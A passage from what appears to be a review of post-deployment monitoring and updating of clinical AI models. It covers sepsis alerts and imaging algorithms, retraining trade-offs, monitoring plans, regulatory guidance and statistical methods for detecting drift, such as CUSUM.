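Measurable drift may not matter to patients. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) examined models for kidney injury, sepsis and delirium at several hospitals. The AUROCs were stable over time, but calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium. The researchers then weighed the benefit of correct alerts against the harm of false ones at a range of thresholds, and found that the calibration shift made no difference to the models' usefulness. Miscalibration does harm when it moves patients across the threshold at which staff act. If the threshold is 15%, it hardly matters whether a patient's predicted risk is 40%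 or 50%.

This evidence comes from a fairly small number of systems. In *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) examined 25 reviews and found that mature evidence from systems in routine care was still sparse. Most of the longer studies ran models on old records. Kopanitsa had to exclude systems that had been retrained or adjusted, which may have been the ones declining fastest.

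### What updates have achieved

Evidence about updates is even scarcer, partly because manufacturers seldom report retraining. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating AI Adaptation*, traced the history of 416 AI devices through FDA documents up to July 2023. Manufacturers had updated 101 of them but reported retraining only six on new data. The most common update, made to 55 devices, added a task, such as finding fractures in the ankle as well as the wrist. For three of the six retrained devices, the manufacturer gave some indication of how much data it had added. For the others, it used phrases such as "a larger database".

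The true number is probably higher than six, since another 22 devices reported changes to the model without explaining them. The count also leaves out any retraining that didn't lead to a new FDA submission. Wu and colleagues suspect the number is low because companies earn more from new features than from maintaining old ones. The public record contains very little evidence on whether retraining an approved device helps patients.

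Wu and colleagues therefore ran their own experiment on models that detect pneumothorax (collapsed lung) on chest X-rays. They trained a model at each of three American hospitals (Stanford, Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, and the National Institutes of Health, NIH), tested each model at the other two, and then retrained it on 5,000 images from the new hospital. The figures are AUROCs before and after retraining.

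| Trained at | Retrained for | At the new hospital | Back at the old hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Beth Israel | 0.830 to 0.867 | 0.853 to 0.688 |
| Stanford | NIH | 0.823 to 0.835 | 0.853 to 0.632 |
| Beth Israel | Stanford | 0.799 to 0.821 | 0.878 to 0.717 |
| Beth Israel | NIH | 0.782 to 0.850 | 0.878 to 0.610 |
| NIH | Stanford | 0.727 to 0.809 | 0.835 to 0.739 |
| NIH | Beth Israel | 0.645 to 0.883 | 0.835 to 0.691 |

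Retraining improved every model's performance at the new hospital, although the gain for Stanford's model at the NIH was small enough to be chance. In the last row, retraining on 5,000 local images made a poor model as good as the one originally trained on Beth Israel's data. But every retrained model did much worse at its original hospital. The average loss was 0.176, more than twice the average gain of about 0.075 at the new hospital.

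The method was partly to blame, because the researchers adjusted every parameter using only images from the new hospital, without the usual remedies for forgetting. These were research models, not approved products. Still, the experiment shows how a company could honestly report that an update improved its model while hospitals that had been happy with the old version got a worse one. Wu and colleagues want regulators to allow a separate version for each site, which would avoid the trade-off but has the same drawback as recalibrating at each site.

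Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used past records from Toronto hospitals to study how data shifted between hospitals and over time. Their system checked for harmful shifts without waiting for patients' outcomes, and could then adapt a model that predicted deaths. Retraining the model when the system detected a shift improved predictions during the COVID-19 pandemic. Adapting a model from one kind of hospital to another also helped, but it helped some hospitals more than others. Because the study used past records, no clinician acted on the retrained models.

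The largest comparison of an old and a new version in actual use is *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which covered 227,091 encounters at four American health systems that had switched to the second version of Epic's model. The hospitals kept the first version running in the background, so both scored the same patients. The second version was better at every site and every threshold. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the first. With thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the second version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the first.

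The second version, which Epic released in 2022, is a real improvement, but more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first in August 2025. The study doesn't show that newer data fixed a model that had degraded with age, because Epic had also replaced a regression with a different kind of model and dealt with earlier criticisms of its methods. All four health systems had also adjusted the new version to their own patients. Wong and colleagues could not test it without that adjustment, so nobody knows how much of the gain came from the better design and how much from the local adjustment.

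The comparison may also make the new version look slightly better than it is, because clinicians saw its alerts and the study's definition of sepsis relied on orders that an alert can prompt. The rate of recorded sepsis did not rise after the switch, so this effect was probably small. The study did not examine whether fewer patients died.

Updating to a more accurate model can even make decisions worse. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues had people carry out an online task with advice from an AI, and the people gradually learned when to trust it. The researchers then replaced the AI with a more accurate one that made mistakes in different places. People kept trusting the AI where the old one had been right, and together they did worse than before the update. The task was simple and the participants were paid volunteers, so clinicians might adapt faster or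 have other ways of noticing an error. But the same could easily happen to a pathologist who has learned on which slides the software marks too much tissue. As a remedy, Bansal and colleagues suggest penalising a new version during training for errors that the old version did not make.

### Which problems an update can repair

Updating works best when the patients have changed but the model still ranks them correctly. Heart surgery became safer while EuroSCORE kept predicting deaths at the old rate, and a new intercept would probably have removed most of that error. Retraining is necessary when the relationship between the inputs and the outcome has changed, as when a vaccine or a new treatment changes who dies of a disease. Davis and colleagues recommend that hospitals respond to periods of rapid drift rather than rely only on an annual or twice-yearly schedule.

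An update can also correct a model's poor fit to the site, as the pneumothorax models show, but the hospital needs it before the model goes into use. Monthly updates afterwards add little if the first version never suited the patients. The threshold also needs to suit the site. In Wong and colleagues' 2026 study, the threshold needed to detect 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, even though both had trained the model locally. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have missed many more patients.

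Retraining is most likely to be a mistake when the workflow has changed. If the sepsis alert becomes less accurate because blood results have started to reach it two hours late, the hospital should find out why they are late. Retraining on the late results would teach the model to predict without them, and it might then give them too little weight once the delay is fixed. Retraining makes sense if the change is permanent, such as a new scanner or a new way of coding diagnoses.

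Updating a model can't fix some failures of this kind. The second Epic model can't give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. At the University of Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the definition within that hour and had no blood count yet, so the model could not have warned anyone about them in time. At Emory the figure was 10%. These patients would benefit from having blood drawn sooner, but not from a better model that needs the same test.

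The three causes can occur together, and Kopanitsa's results suggest that hospitals may often mistake a workflow problem for a change in their patients. This weakens the argument for automatic updates, since software that retrains whenever performance falls does so without identifying the cause. Leaving a frozen model alone doesn't solve the problem either, because late blood results harm patients whether or not the model is updated.

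### Running both versions on the same patients

Hospitals could settle much of the disagreement more easily if they routinely ran old and new versions side by side. Suppose the invented hospital instead uses the old sepsis alert for six months and the new one for the next six, with 500 sepsis patients in each period. The old version finds 80% of them and the new one 84%. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in ten, and the patients may also have changed between the two periods.

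Now suppose that both versions score the same 500 patients. The new version finds 35 whom the old one missed, and the old one finds 15 whom the new one missed. The difference is still four points, but chance would produce such an uneven split less than 1% of the time. A change in the season or the mix of patients affects both versions, so it can't explain why one finds more patients than the other.

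The hospital should keep the old version running in the background after the switch, as the four health systems did with Epic's first model. This takes few resources because the model is frozen. Over the years, the hospital would see how fast the original's performance declines on its own patients and whether each update still beats it. To find out how much of an update's benefit comes from newer data, the manufacturer could also train the new design on the old data and run that version alongside the others. None of the studies of deployed clinical models described here made that comparison.

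Silent running can test a model's accuracy but not how its output affects clinicians' decisions, as Yousef, Attia and colleagues (2026) point out in *High Time for Pathology AI*. It would not have revealed the problem that Bansal and colleagues found. To detect that kind of problem, a hospital would have to show the old version to some staff and the new one to others, preferably by assigning wards or weeks at random, and compare how soon patients with sepsis get treatment. The staff would need time to get used to the new version first, or the trial would mainly measure their initial reaction to the change.

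## What monitoring must cover while a frozen model is in use

A hospital can run two versions side by side to find out whether an update is better, but between updates somebody still has to notice when the version in use stops being safe. All three positions on updates depend on this monitoring.

A monitoring plan should start from the safety requirements. If a hospital starts from the data that are easiest to collect, it may track many figures and still get no warning of the failures that could harm patients.

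### From a requirement to a monitor

Each safety requirement rests on assumptions about the patients, the data and the staff, and each assumption needs a monitor, as Picardi and colleagues propose for safety cases in general. *Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception* recommends writing the plan before deployment and naming the baseline performance, data feeds, thresholds, review dates, responsible people, escalation routes and criteria for rollback. For the invented sepsis alert, the core of such a plan might look like this, with illustrative thresholds:

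| Requirement | Assumption | Signal | Threshold | Owner | First action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of at least 75% overall | Most blood results arrive within two hours | Share of results that arrive on time | Below 90% on any day | Laboratory manager | Fix the delay and screen affected patients by hand |
| Sensitivity of at least 75% overall | The model still recognises sepsis in current patients | Sensitivity among confirmed cases | Below 77% in a quarter | Lead sepsis doctor | Review the missed cases |
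| Sensitivity of at least 75% in each listed group | About a tenth of sepsis patients are immunosuppressed | Their share of sepsis patients | Above 15% in a quarter | Safety lead | Check whether the evidence for the group still applies |
| Sensitivity of at least 75% in each listed group | The model works well enough for immunosuppressed patients | Their sensitivity over 12 months | Below 75% | Safety lead | Add manual screening for the group |
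| At most 60 alerts a week | False alerts stay near their present level | Average weekly alerts over four weeks | Above 57 | Senior ward nurse | Find the cause and arrange extra staff |
| Staff recognise at least 90% of cases in time | Nurses respond promptly | Alerts with no assessment within an hour | More than 10% in a week | Ward manager | Check workload and shift changes |
| Staff recognise at least 90% of cases in time | Nurses find most of the patients whom the model misses | Share of missed cases that nurses find | Below 55% in a quarter | Senior ward nurse | Retrain staff and restart screening rounds |
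| All of the above | Every patient gets a score from the approved version | Unscored patients, and the version and threshold in use | More than 1% unscored, or any mismatch | IT lead | Screen unscored patients by hand and restore the approved version |

The model now finds 80% of sepsis cases, so nurses must find at least half of the rest for the hospital to reach the required 90%. Setting the threshold for nurses at 55% leaves a little room. The alert count is a four-week average because, with 52 alerts in a typical week, chance alone would push the weekly count above 60 about one week in eight.

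Every row has an owner because monitoring otherwise tends to be nobody's job. For *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (2025), Owens, Griffen and Damaraju interviewed 21 experts, most of them in the United States. Nearly all knew that models can degrade, and most could describe failures, but they had usually discovered these by chance. One recalled a hospital laboratory system that produced wrong results for six months, until a researcher remarked that the data made no sense. The owner also needs the authority to carry out the action. For example, a ward manager who is responsible for late blood results but can't change how the laboratory works can only report the problem, not fix it.

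### Data feeds and equipment

Checks on incoming data give the earliest warning, since they don't have to wait for a diagnosis. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on managing AI-enabled devices mentions missing values, duplicate records and data of the wrong type. These checks are useful even if the patients haven't changed, because in Kopanitsa's study late and missing inputs explained more of the variation in calibration than the mix of patients did.

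The Mayo Clinic has put 17 of its own imaging algorithms into use, and together they run more than 10,000 times a week. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) reports that after the clinic began systematic monitoring in 2024, it found that the weekly run count of an algorithm that processes brain scans had fallen to zero. Somebody had changed the label on the scans, and the routing software no longer recognised them. Before 2024, the team often learned of such failures from radiologists who were waiting for the results.

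Another of the clinic's algorithms, which outlines arteries in the head and neck, began to fail on images from a new type of CT scanner. The monthly failure rate climbed through much of 2024, but the running average stayed below 5%, so anyone who looked only at the average would have seen little wrong. Specialists reported individual failures, but each seemed unique. The team didn't compare all the failures until the annual review, when it traced them to very large images and very thin slices.

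Data checks can't detect a value that is wrong but plausible. The faulty laboratory system in Owens and colleagues' interviews still delivered results, so a check for missing values would have found nothing. Changed inputs also don't prove that the model has got worse. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore want hospitals to treat a change in the data and a loss of performance as separate questions, each with its own statistical test.

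### The output and the alert rate

A hospital can also monitor the model's scores without knowing which of them are right. In *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), the Royal College of Radiologists describes a breast-screening site where the AI began to flag nearly half of all mammograms, three times as many as before. Staff could see that something was wrong without waiting for biopsy results. The AI had not changed, but the site had installed new software on the mammography machines, which altered the contrast and processing of the images.

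Detecting smaller shifts requires a more sensitive measure. *Postdeployment Monitoring and Surveillance Methods, Guidelines, and Possibilities for AI in Radiology* (Venugopal, Khubchandani and colleagues, 2026) compares each week's predictions with those from the start of deployment and calculates how far the two distributions diverge. In its example, one scanner gets a software update in week 6 and the divergence crosses the threshold in week 7.

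The alert rate can also stay the same while the model becomes unsafe. Suppose that over a year the sepsis alert misses 100 more patients with sepsis and flags 100 more without it. The hospital still gets 2,700 alerts, or 52 a week, but sensitivity has fallen from 80% to 70%. Conversely, the rate may rise only because more patients have sepsis. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a feasibility study of software that monitors chest X-ray AI, adjusts for patients' age and sex before it looks for a change in the rate of findings. This helps, but it can't account for every difference between one month's patients and the next.

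### Confirmed outcomes and patient groups

Checking the model's accuracy requires comparing its output with what was actually wrong with the patients. The Royal College of Radiologists prefers pathology results or the patient's final outcome as the standard, but accepts the radiologist's report or later scans. It describes two ways to audit software for detecting a collapsed lung. In the simpler audit, staff review only the X-rays the AI flagged, which shows how many of its alerts were correct but not how many cases it missed. In the fuller audit, they search all the radiologists' reports for the condition and examine every disagreement with the AI.

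Even the fuller audit can't detect a collapsed lung that both the AI and the radiologist missed, because it counts the case as a correct negative. This matters more once radiologists can see the AI's output, since they may miss a case because the AI did. The Royal College of Radiologists suggests beginning with a period in which clinicians can't see the results, which at least gives an unbiased baseline. Afterwards, a hospital could have a second reader check a random sample of the cases on which the AI and the radiologist agreed.

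The sepsis alert has a similar problem. Only 200 of the 17,300 admissions it doesn't flag each year involve sepsis, so a random sample of 500 of their records would contain only about six missed cases. Reviewers would do better to start with unflagged patients who died, moved to intensive care or received antibiotics for a suspected serious infection. They should still check a few others at random, because unrecognised sepsis may not have led to any of these.

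*AI-enabled cardiovascular devices* recommends tracking calibration and performance at the thresholds that staff use, with separate figures for different equipment, such as CT scanners from different makers. Calibration matters most if clinicians see the probability itself. If nurses see only an alert, they mainly need to know whether the right patients are above the threshold.

Breaking down results by patient group helps only for groups that someone has listed and that the records identify. The hospital may also have no baseline results for those groups. El Arab and colleagues cite a review of FDA approval documents for 692 AI devices, which found that only 3.6% of the documents reported patients' race or ethnicity and 81.6% did not report age. A hospital that wants to know whether the model has got worse for older patients may therefore have to measure the baseline itself.

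Confirmed outcomes are the strongest evidence, but they arrive late. The FDA's draft also points out that the clinician who sees a model's prognosis may not be the one who later learns whether it was correct. In that case, nobody notices a run of errors unless the hospital links the records of predictions and outcomes.

### How staff use the output

An accurate alert is of little use if nurses reach the patient three hours later. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists several signs of trouble in how people work with a model, including clusters of overrides by clinicians, more calls to the IT department and a change in how long staff take to respond to the output. It recommends that senior clinicians and safety teams interpret these signs at weekly or monthly reviews, and again after any incident or software update.

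Usage figures can reveal misunderstandings. One week at the Mayo Clinic, radiologists appeared to be using a body-composition algorithm far more than usual. The extra activity came from one new user, who wanted the results of a kidney-stone algorithm but was also handling body-composition results that nobody needed. This mattered because accepting a result allows it into the patient's record. The team explained the mistake and improved its training material.

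Overrides are harder to interpret. If nurses dismiss more alerts, the model may be producing more false alarms, or the nurses may be too busy to check. If they dismiss hardly any, the model may be very good, or they may have stopped questioning it. Brady and colleagues cite an experiment in which even the most experienced readers of mammograms did significantly worse when a supposed AI suggested the wrong category. Tracking overrides would have shown high agreement with the AI in the cases where it was wrong.

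A better test of over-reliance is what staff do when the model is wrong. For the sepsis alert, the hospital could measure how often nurses catch sepsis that the alert missed, and how often a false alert leads to unnecessary antibiotics. Both measures require the same case reviews used to check the model's accuracy, so the hospital can collect them at the same time.

### Changes around the model

Some warnings come from outside the data. A new treatment guideline, a merger with another hospital, a different record system or a new scanner can each undermine a safety case. Somebody usually knows about these changes weeks in advance, so the owner of the monitoring plan should hear about them before they happen. At the Mayo Clinic, this means keeping in touch with the scanner technologists and medical physicists who may change the labels on images.

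Accuracy figures may not reveal use outside the intended purpose. The Royal College of Radiologists gives a hypothetical case in which software moves abnormal head scans to the top of the reporting list. The software is not meant for children and does not prioritise the scan of a child with a bleed in the skull. The radiographer sees the abnormality but assumes the software will flag it, and the radiologist reaches the scan several hours late. An audit of the adults the software assessed would not detect this delay.

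In this example the department keeps the software for adults and automatically moves every child's head scan to the top of the list. Monitoring could have prompted this change earlier if it had included a count of the scans that the software did not assess. Brady and colleagues also recommend analysing unprocessed cases, because they may indicate a fault in how the hospital acquires or transfers images.

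### Incidents, availability and the approved version

Incident reports can reveal hazards that nobody listed in advance, such as the assumption that the radiographer made about the child's scan. But somebody has to notice the problem and have time to report it, so a low number of reports is weak evidence of safety. Reports of near misses are especially useful because they can expose a hazard before it harms anyone.

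An investigator also needs the records. In the FAMOS study, the software kept raw input and output data for 30 days, and the researchers could not reanalyse one site's data because they extracted them too late. If the invented hospital had the same policy and a nurse reported in March that an alert had been missed in January, the hospital could not investigate. Freezing the model helps with investigations only if the hospital keeps the inputs, the scores and the version number for long enough.

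A model's availability is easy to measure but can easily be overlooked. If the sepsis alert stops working on one ward, the nurses may assume that the lack of alerts means no patient is at risk. A daily count of patients without a score would reveal the fault.

The hospital must also be able to prove that the version in use is the one it approved. Since October 2024, British regulations on medical radiation have required an inventory of software that helps interpret images made with radiation, including the current version and the year it was installed. The Royal College of Radiologists recommends including other AI devices. To show why versions matter, it describes an update to software that measures lung nodules. When a department ran the old and new versions on the same scans, they disagreed about the number of nodules in 80% of cases. For about a fifth of patients, the difference in measured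 size was large enough to change their follow-up.

A version number may not reveal every change, since someone could alter a threshold or a file without updating it. Helsedirektoratet, the Norwegian Directorate of Health, recommends regular security tests even when the system hasn't changed, partly to detect unauthorised changes. In its draft, the FDA also warns that attackers could shift the input data slightly over time to make a model less accurate. Because the model is frozen, the hospital can run the same stored patient records through it every night and compare the scores with those from the day of approval. If the software always gives the same output for the same input, any difference means that something has changed, but matching scores don't show whether the approved version still suits today's patients.

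### What official guidance leaves open

Professional bodies and regulators broadly agree on this list. The FDA's draft is for manufacturers, while the Royal College of Radiologists writes for hospital departments and organises monitoring around people (whether staff are using the AI as intended), process (whether it handles every relevant image promptly) and product (whether it is accurate).

| Guidance | What to monitor | How often | Threshold for action |
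|---|---|---|---|
| Royal College of Radiologists | People, process and product | In proportion to clinical risk, with extra care after updates | Each department sets its own |
| Helsedirektoratet | Technical performance, clinical results and security | Continuous monitoring for drift, with periodic clinical validation | None given |
| Brady and colleagues | Accuracy, image settings, patient characteristics and unprocessed scans | At least yearly, more often if the risk is higher | Each site decides |
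| FDA draft | Performance, patients, input data and user behaviour | Often enough to respond in a timely manner | None given |

The first three documents all advise checking performance again when a new version arrives. Helsedirektoratet recommends using a fixed test dataset for this, and Brady and colleagues stress that a hospital can't assume the manufacturer's improvement will carry over to its own patients. The Royal College of Radiologists and Brady and colleagues both want formal local oversight, and the College also wants a named person in charge of monitoring.

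None of these documents specifies how large a fall in sensitivity should lead a hospital to act. The Royal College of Radiologists comes closest, with an illustrative example in which disagreement between the AI and radiologists rises from 3% to 8% over two audits and prompts a review, but it doesn't explain why 8% would be too high. The yearly minimum in Brady and colleagues' statement is also ambiguous. One passage calls for re-evaluating every model's performance each year, and another for re-evaluating each year whether performance needs assessing.

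Hospitals have good reason to set their own thresholds, because the right one depends on the hazard and on who else might catch an error. But they need staff who can work it out. Brady and colleagues expect continuous monitoring to be too expensive for most institutions to develop themselves, and few hospitals have a team like the Mayo Clinic's. Manufacturers could supply default thresholds for hospitals to adapt, and explain the reasoning behind them.

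American manufacturers have little obligation to plan for monitoring before a device reaches the market. The FDA expects them to monitor performance as part of their quality systems, but under its draft guidance a 510(k) application generally doesn't have to include a monitoring plan. The agency may require one for a new type of device or as a condition of premarket approval. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI tools for health care had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

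In its 2025 request for comment, the FDA asked which measures people use, what triggers a closer evaluation, how they define and respond to a decline, and how they balance automated monitoring with expert review. The comment period closed on 1 December 2025, and the agency stressed that the document was neither draft nor final guidance. The FDA's questions largely match the gaps in the other documents.

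### How little hospitals have tested

The lack of thresholds partly reflects a lack of evidence. The 25 reviews that El Arab and colleagues examined consistently recommended monitoring but contained little evidence from routine care. The most relevant review, by Andersen and colleagues, collected 39 sources on monitoring in 2024, and only nine described a method that anyone had tested or used in a clinic. Three dealt with fairness between patient groups, and only one of those described a method in clinical use.

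Another review examined frameworks for introducing AI into health care and found that 84% covered planning, but only 24% covered improvement after deployment. A hospital that follows a typical framework may therefore get very little advice on maintaining a model after buying it.

These figures cover only publications, so they may leave out hospitals that monitor well but haven't written about it. El Arab and colleagues also caution that several of the reviews may draw on the same sources, so repeated recommendations don't count as independent support. But a second 2026 review, *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, also found limited direct evidence on live monitoring. Owens and colleagues found no structured, well-resourced maintenance plans among the institutions their interviewees knew, even large academic ones.

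The Mayo Clinic's account is a partial exception. It shows that tracking run counts and failure rates can uncover real faults, which people can then fix. However, the authors built and run the algorithms themselves, and they report mostly technical faults. They don't compare patients' outcomes with and without monitoring, so it is plausible but unproven that this work prevents harm.

### From an investigation to a rollback

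When a signal crosses its threshold, the hospital's response can range from investigating to switching the model off. The response should depend on how much harm could occur while the hospital looks for the cause. A slight rise in false alerts leaves time to investigate first. If the alert may have stopped working for immunosuppressed patients, the hospital should protect them at once and investigate afterwards.

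An investigation should start with the simplest causes by checking whether the data are arriving, whether the approved version is running, and whether anyone has changed the equipment or the definition of sepsis. Reviewers should suspect the model only after these checks. *Keeping an Eye on AI* also recommends that they consider a confusing display, a heavy workload or poor training.

Meanwhile, the hospital can warn users. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, a study of a risk score used by the US Veterans Health Administration, recommends real-time alerts to users about expected problems with a model's performance. The warning needs to include instructions. If nurses hear only that more sepsis alerts are false, they may respond more slowly to the true ones. It would be safer to tell them to keep assessing every flagged patient and to take extra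 care with a specified group of patients.

A restriction limits the model to cases where it still works. The Mayo Clinic stopped sending very large images and very thin slices to its artery algorithm while the team developed a new model, because the algorithm had sometimes run for over an hour on such images before failing. Specialists took a median of 44 minutes to outline the arteries from scratch and 19 minutes when they started from the algorithm's output, so waiting for a failure was worse than not using the algorithm. In Venugopal and colleagues' example, the hospital pauses the AI while engineers correct how the software prepares images from the updated scanner. The AI returns to use after retesting, and the divergence is back to normal by week 10.

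Changing the threshold instead is also an update. The breast-screening site reduced its excess recalls by setting a new threshold for the new mammography software, and it checked that the AI still detected cancers. The invented hospital would need to check detection too, since a higher threshold could push sensitivity among immunosuppressed patients below 75%. Someone must test the new threshold against every requirement, record who approved it and decide when to review it, because a threshold chosen for a bad winter may be wrong by May.

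If the problem began with an update, the hospital can return to the earlier version. This works only if that version still runs on the current record system and still suits the current patients, which is another reason to keep it running in the background. Rollback won't help if the problem has another cause. For example, an earlier version of the sepsis alert would receive the same late blood results.

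The last option is care without the model. The University of Michigan was able to switch off its sepsis alerts in 2020, but this may be harder for a hospital that has reorganised its work around an alert. With the invented alert, staff recognise about 92% of sepsis cases in time. If nurses on ordinary rounds would find 60% of all cases without it, switching it off would leave about 320 more patients a year unrecognised, or six a week. Even a fairly poor model might be better than none, unless it makes staff less careful. For example, if the model found only 40% of cases and nurses who trusted it found 30% of the rest, the hospital would recognise 58%, slightly less than the 60% nurses would find without it.

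A hospital therefore needs a replacement ready before it suspends the model. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) argues that monitoring is insufficient without a fallback method for systems that learn during use, and this applies equally to frozen ones. Brady and colleagues want institutions to decide in advance how they will operate while they investigate a failure. For sepsis, the fallback might be a paper checklist that nurses complete for every patient on each shift, with extra staff to do it. Nurses who joined after the alert was introduced may never have used the checklist, so the hospital should occasionally practise a shift without the alert while the model still runs in the background and can catch the patients they miss.

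## Whether monitoring can detect a safety failure in time

Freezing a model keeps patients safe only if the hospital notices a failure before it has harmed many of them. How soon the hospital notices depends mostly on how many confirmed cases it sees. It could discover a total failure of the invented sepsis alert within days, but a moderate decline in a small group of patients might go on unnoticed for more than a year. Treatment also makes the alert harder to check, because a working alert prompts treatment that changes the outcomes the hospital would use to check it.

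### How many cases a hospital needs

Suppose the alert's sensitivity falls from 80% to 70%, which is below the required 75%. The hospital counts how many confirmed sepsis cases the alert flagged. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if sensitivity is still 80%, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 70%. The number of cases it needs is

n = [(1.645 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.842 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) / (0.8 − 0.7)]² ≈ 109

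The values 1.645 and 0.842 correspond to the 5% and the 80% in the normal distribution. The hospital sees about 19 sepsis cases a week, so collecting 109 cases takes nearly six weeks. Immunosuppressed patients account for a tenth of the cases, so the same test takes about thirteen months for them.

| Fall in sensitivity | Confirmed cases needed | Whole hospital | Group with a tenth of the cases |
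|---|---|---|---|
| 80% to 60% | 29 | 11 days | 3.5 months |
| 80% to 70% | 109 | Nearly 6 weeks | 13 months |
| 80% to 75% | About 420 | 5 months | Over 4 years |

Halving the size of the fall roughly quadruples the number of cases needed to detect it. The table assumes that the hospital knows the original sensitivity exactly. If the hospital had to estimate it from an earlier period of the same length, detecting a fall from 80% to 70% would take about 230 cases in each period.

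During the 109 cases, the alert would miss about 11 more patients than it should. If nurses find 60% of them, four or five patients go unrecognised because of the fault. The count is the same for the immunosuppressed group, but all 11 come from that small group and the fault lasts more than a year. When the hospital writes its safety requirements, it should decide whether detection this late counts as "in time".

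### Repeated tests and false alarms

Repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. If a hospital runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate every month on a model that hasn't changed, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. If it runs the test every month for each of ten patient groups, it should expect about six false alarms a year. Making each test stricter reduces false alarms, but dividing the 5% among the ten groups raises the number of cases needed from 109 to about 200, which is two years' worth for the immunosuppressed patients.

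The illustrative monitoring plan for the alert called for a review if sensitivity fell below 77% in a quarter. With 250 cases a quarter, chance alone would trigger a review in about one of every eight quarters. The plan would almost certainly catch a fall to 70%, but only at the end of the quarter, after up to 25 additional missed cases.

Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, argue that monitoring in health care should aim to limit patients' exposure to a faulty model, which puts a premium on speed. They use variants of the cumulative sum (CUSUM), a method from industrial quality control that dates from 1954. Instead of waiting for a fixed number of cases, the hospital updates a running total, S, after each confirmed case:

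S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + w_t)

The weight w_t is the natural log of the ratio between the result's probability at 70% sensitivity and its probability at 80%. If the alert missed the case, w_t is ln(0.3/0.2), or about +0.41. If the alert caught it, w_t is ln(0.7/0.8), or about −0.13. An alarm sounds when the total reaches a set threshold.

Each missed case raises the total by about as much as three caught cases lower it. At 80% sensitivity, the alert catches four cases for each one it misses, so the total keeps returning to zero. At 70%, it catches only 2.3 for each miss, so the total rises. Because the total can't go below zero, a long period of good performance doesn't delay a later alarm.

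The height determines the trade between speed and false alarms. These are approximate averages for a total that starts at zero:

| Alarm height | Time between false alarms at 80% | Time to detect a fall to 70% | The same for a group with 100 cases a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 800 cases, or 10 months | 80 cases, or 4 weeks | 10 months |
| 4 | 2,400 cases, or 2.4 years | 115 cases, or 6 weeks | 14 months |
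| 5 | 7,000 cases, or 7 years | 150 cases, or 8 weeks | 18 months |

Raising the height of the alarm threshold from 3 to 5 makes false alarms almost nine times rarer but delays detection across the whole hospital by about four weeks. A hospital with few staff to investigate alarms might reasonably choose 5, because staff who investigate a false alarm every few months may stop taking alarms seriously.

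The CUSUM is somewhat faster than repeating the 109-case test on successive blocks of cases. The repeated tests would give a false alarm about every 2,200 cases, much like a CUSUM with a height of 4, but would need 136 cases on average to detect the fall, even if it began exactly at the start of a block. The CUSUM's advantage is greater when the failure is severe. If the alert stopped working altogether, a CUSUM with a height of 3 would signal after eight consecutive misses, about three days' worth of cases. A CUSUM of any height would be slow to detect a moderate decline in a small group.

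### Outcomes that arrive late or never

These delays include only the time it takes for cases to occur. If reviewers need another month to confirm each case, a six-week delay becomes ten weeks. For some models, the outcome is an event years later, such as death or a second cancer.

Hospitals can shorten the wait by tracking an earlier outcome. In their 2022 paper on quality improvement, Feng and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts 30-day survival. The hospital can check how well the model predicts five-day survival and treat any change as a warning. Dolin and colleagues list other substitutes, including billing codes and laboratory results, but caution that these can be noisy and can become less reliable over time. For example, a hospital that used antibiotic orders as a substitute for confirmed sepsis would be misled if its doctors became more cautious about prescribing.

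Some outcomes are never recorded. Suppose the alert's sensitivity has fallen to 70%, so it misses 300 of 1,000 cases, but the hospital only ever confirms half of those it missed. Its records would show 700 caught cases and 150 missed, an apparent sensitivity of 82%. The model would appear to meet its requirement comfortably while breaching it.

Dolin and colleagues propose ways for hospitals to learn more from the few confirmed outcomes they have. One formal test checks whether performance has fallen by more than an agreed amount since deployment, and another checks whether it is below a fixed minimum. To save effort, hospitals can choose the most informative records to review, using selection methods that keep the test's error rate under control. They also suggest testing whether the pattern of right and wrong predictions has shifted among patients, which can reveal a decline in one group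 even when average performance is unchanged.

Both performance tests assume that the model is still good enough unless the data show otherwise. A hospital with few cases will therefore usually get no alarm. The lack of an alarm there is weak evidence that the model is safe and is not enough for a safety case. Dolin and colleagues present their framework as a proposal and list scarce outcomes, gradual decline and the search for affected groups as open problems.

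### Whether changes in the inputs give an early warning

Input data are available immediately, so a hospital could look for trouble in them first. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tested this with 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. A model checked each image for 14 findings. The researchers tracked the model's AUROC and ran a statistical test that used no diagnoses and compared recent images and predictions with earlier ones.

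When COVID-19 arrived in March 2020, the average AUROC barely changed, so tracking performance missed a large change in the patients. The statistical test detected that change, though with a delay. It isn't clear that tracking performance also missed a failure, because the model may have gone on recognising the findings it was trained to recognise, which didn't include COVID-19. Kore and colleagues see the test mainly as a prompt to measure performance again when up-to-date diagnoses are unavailable or expensive.

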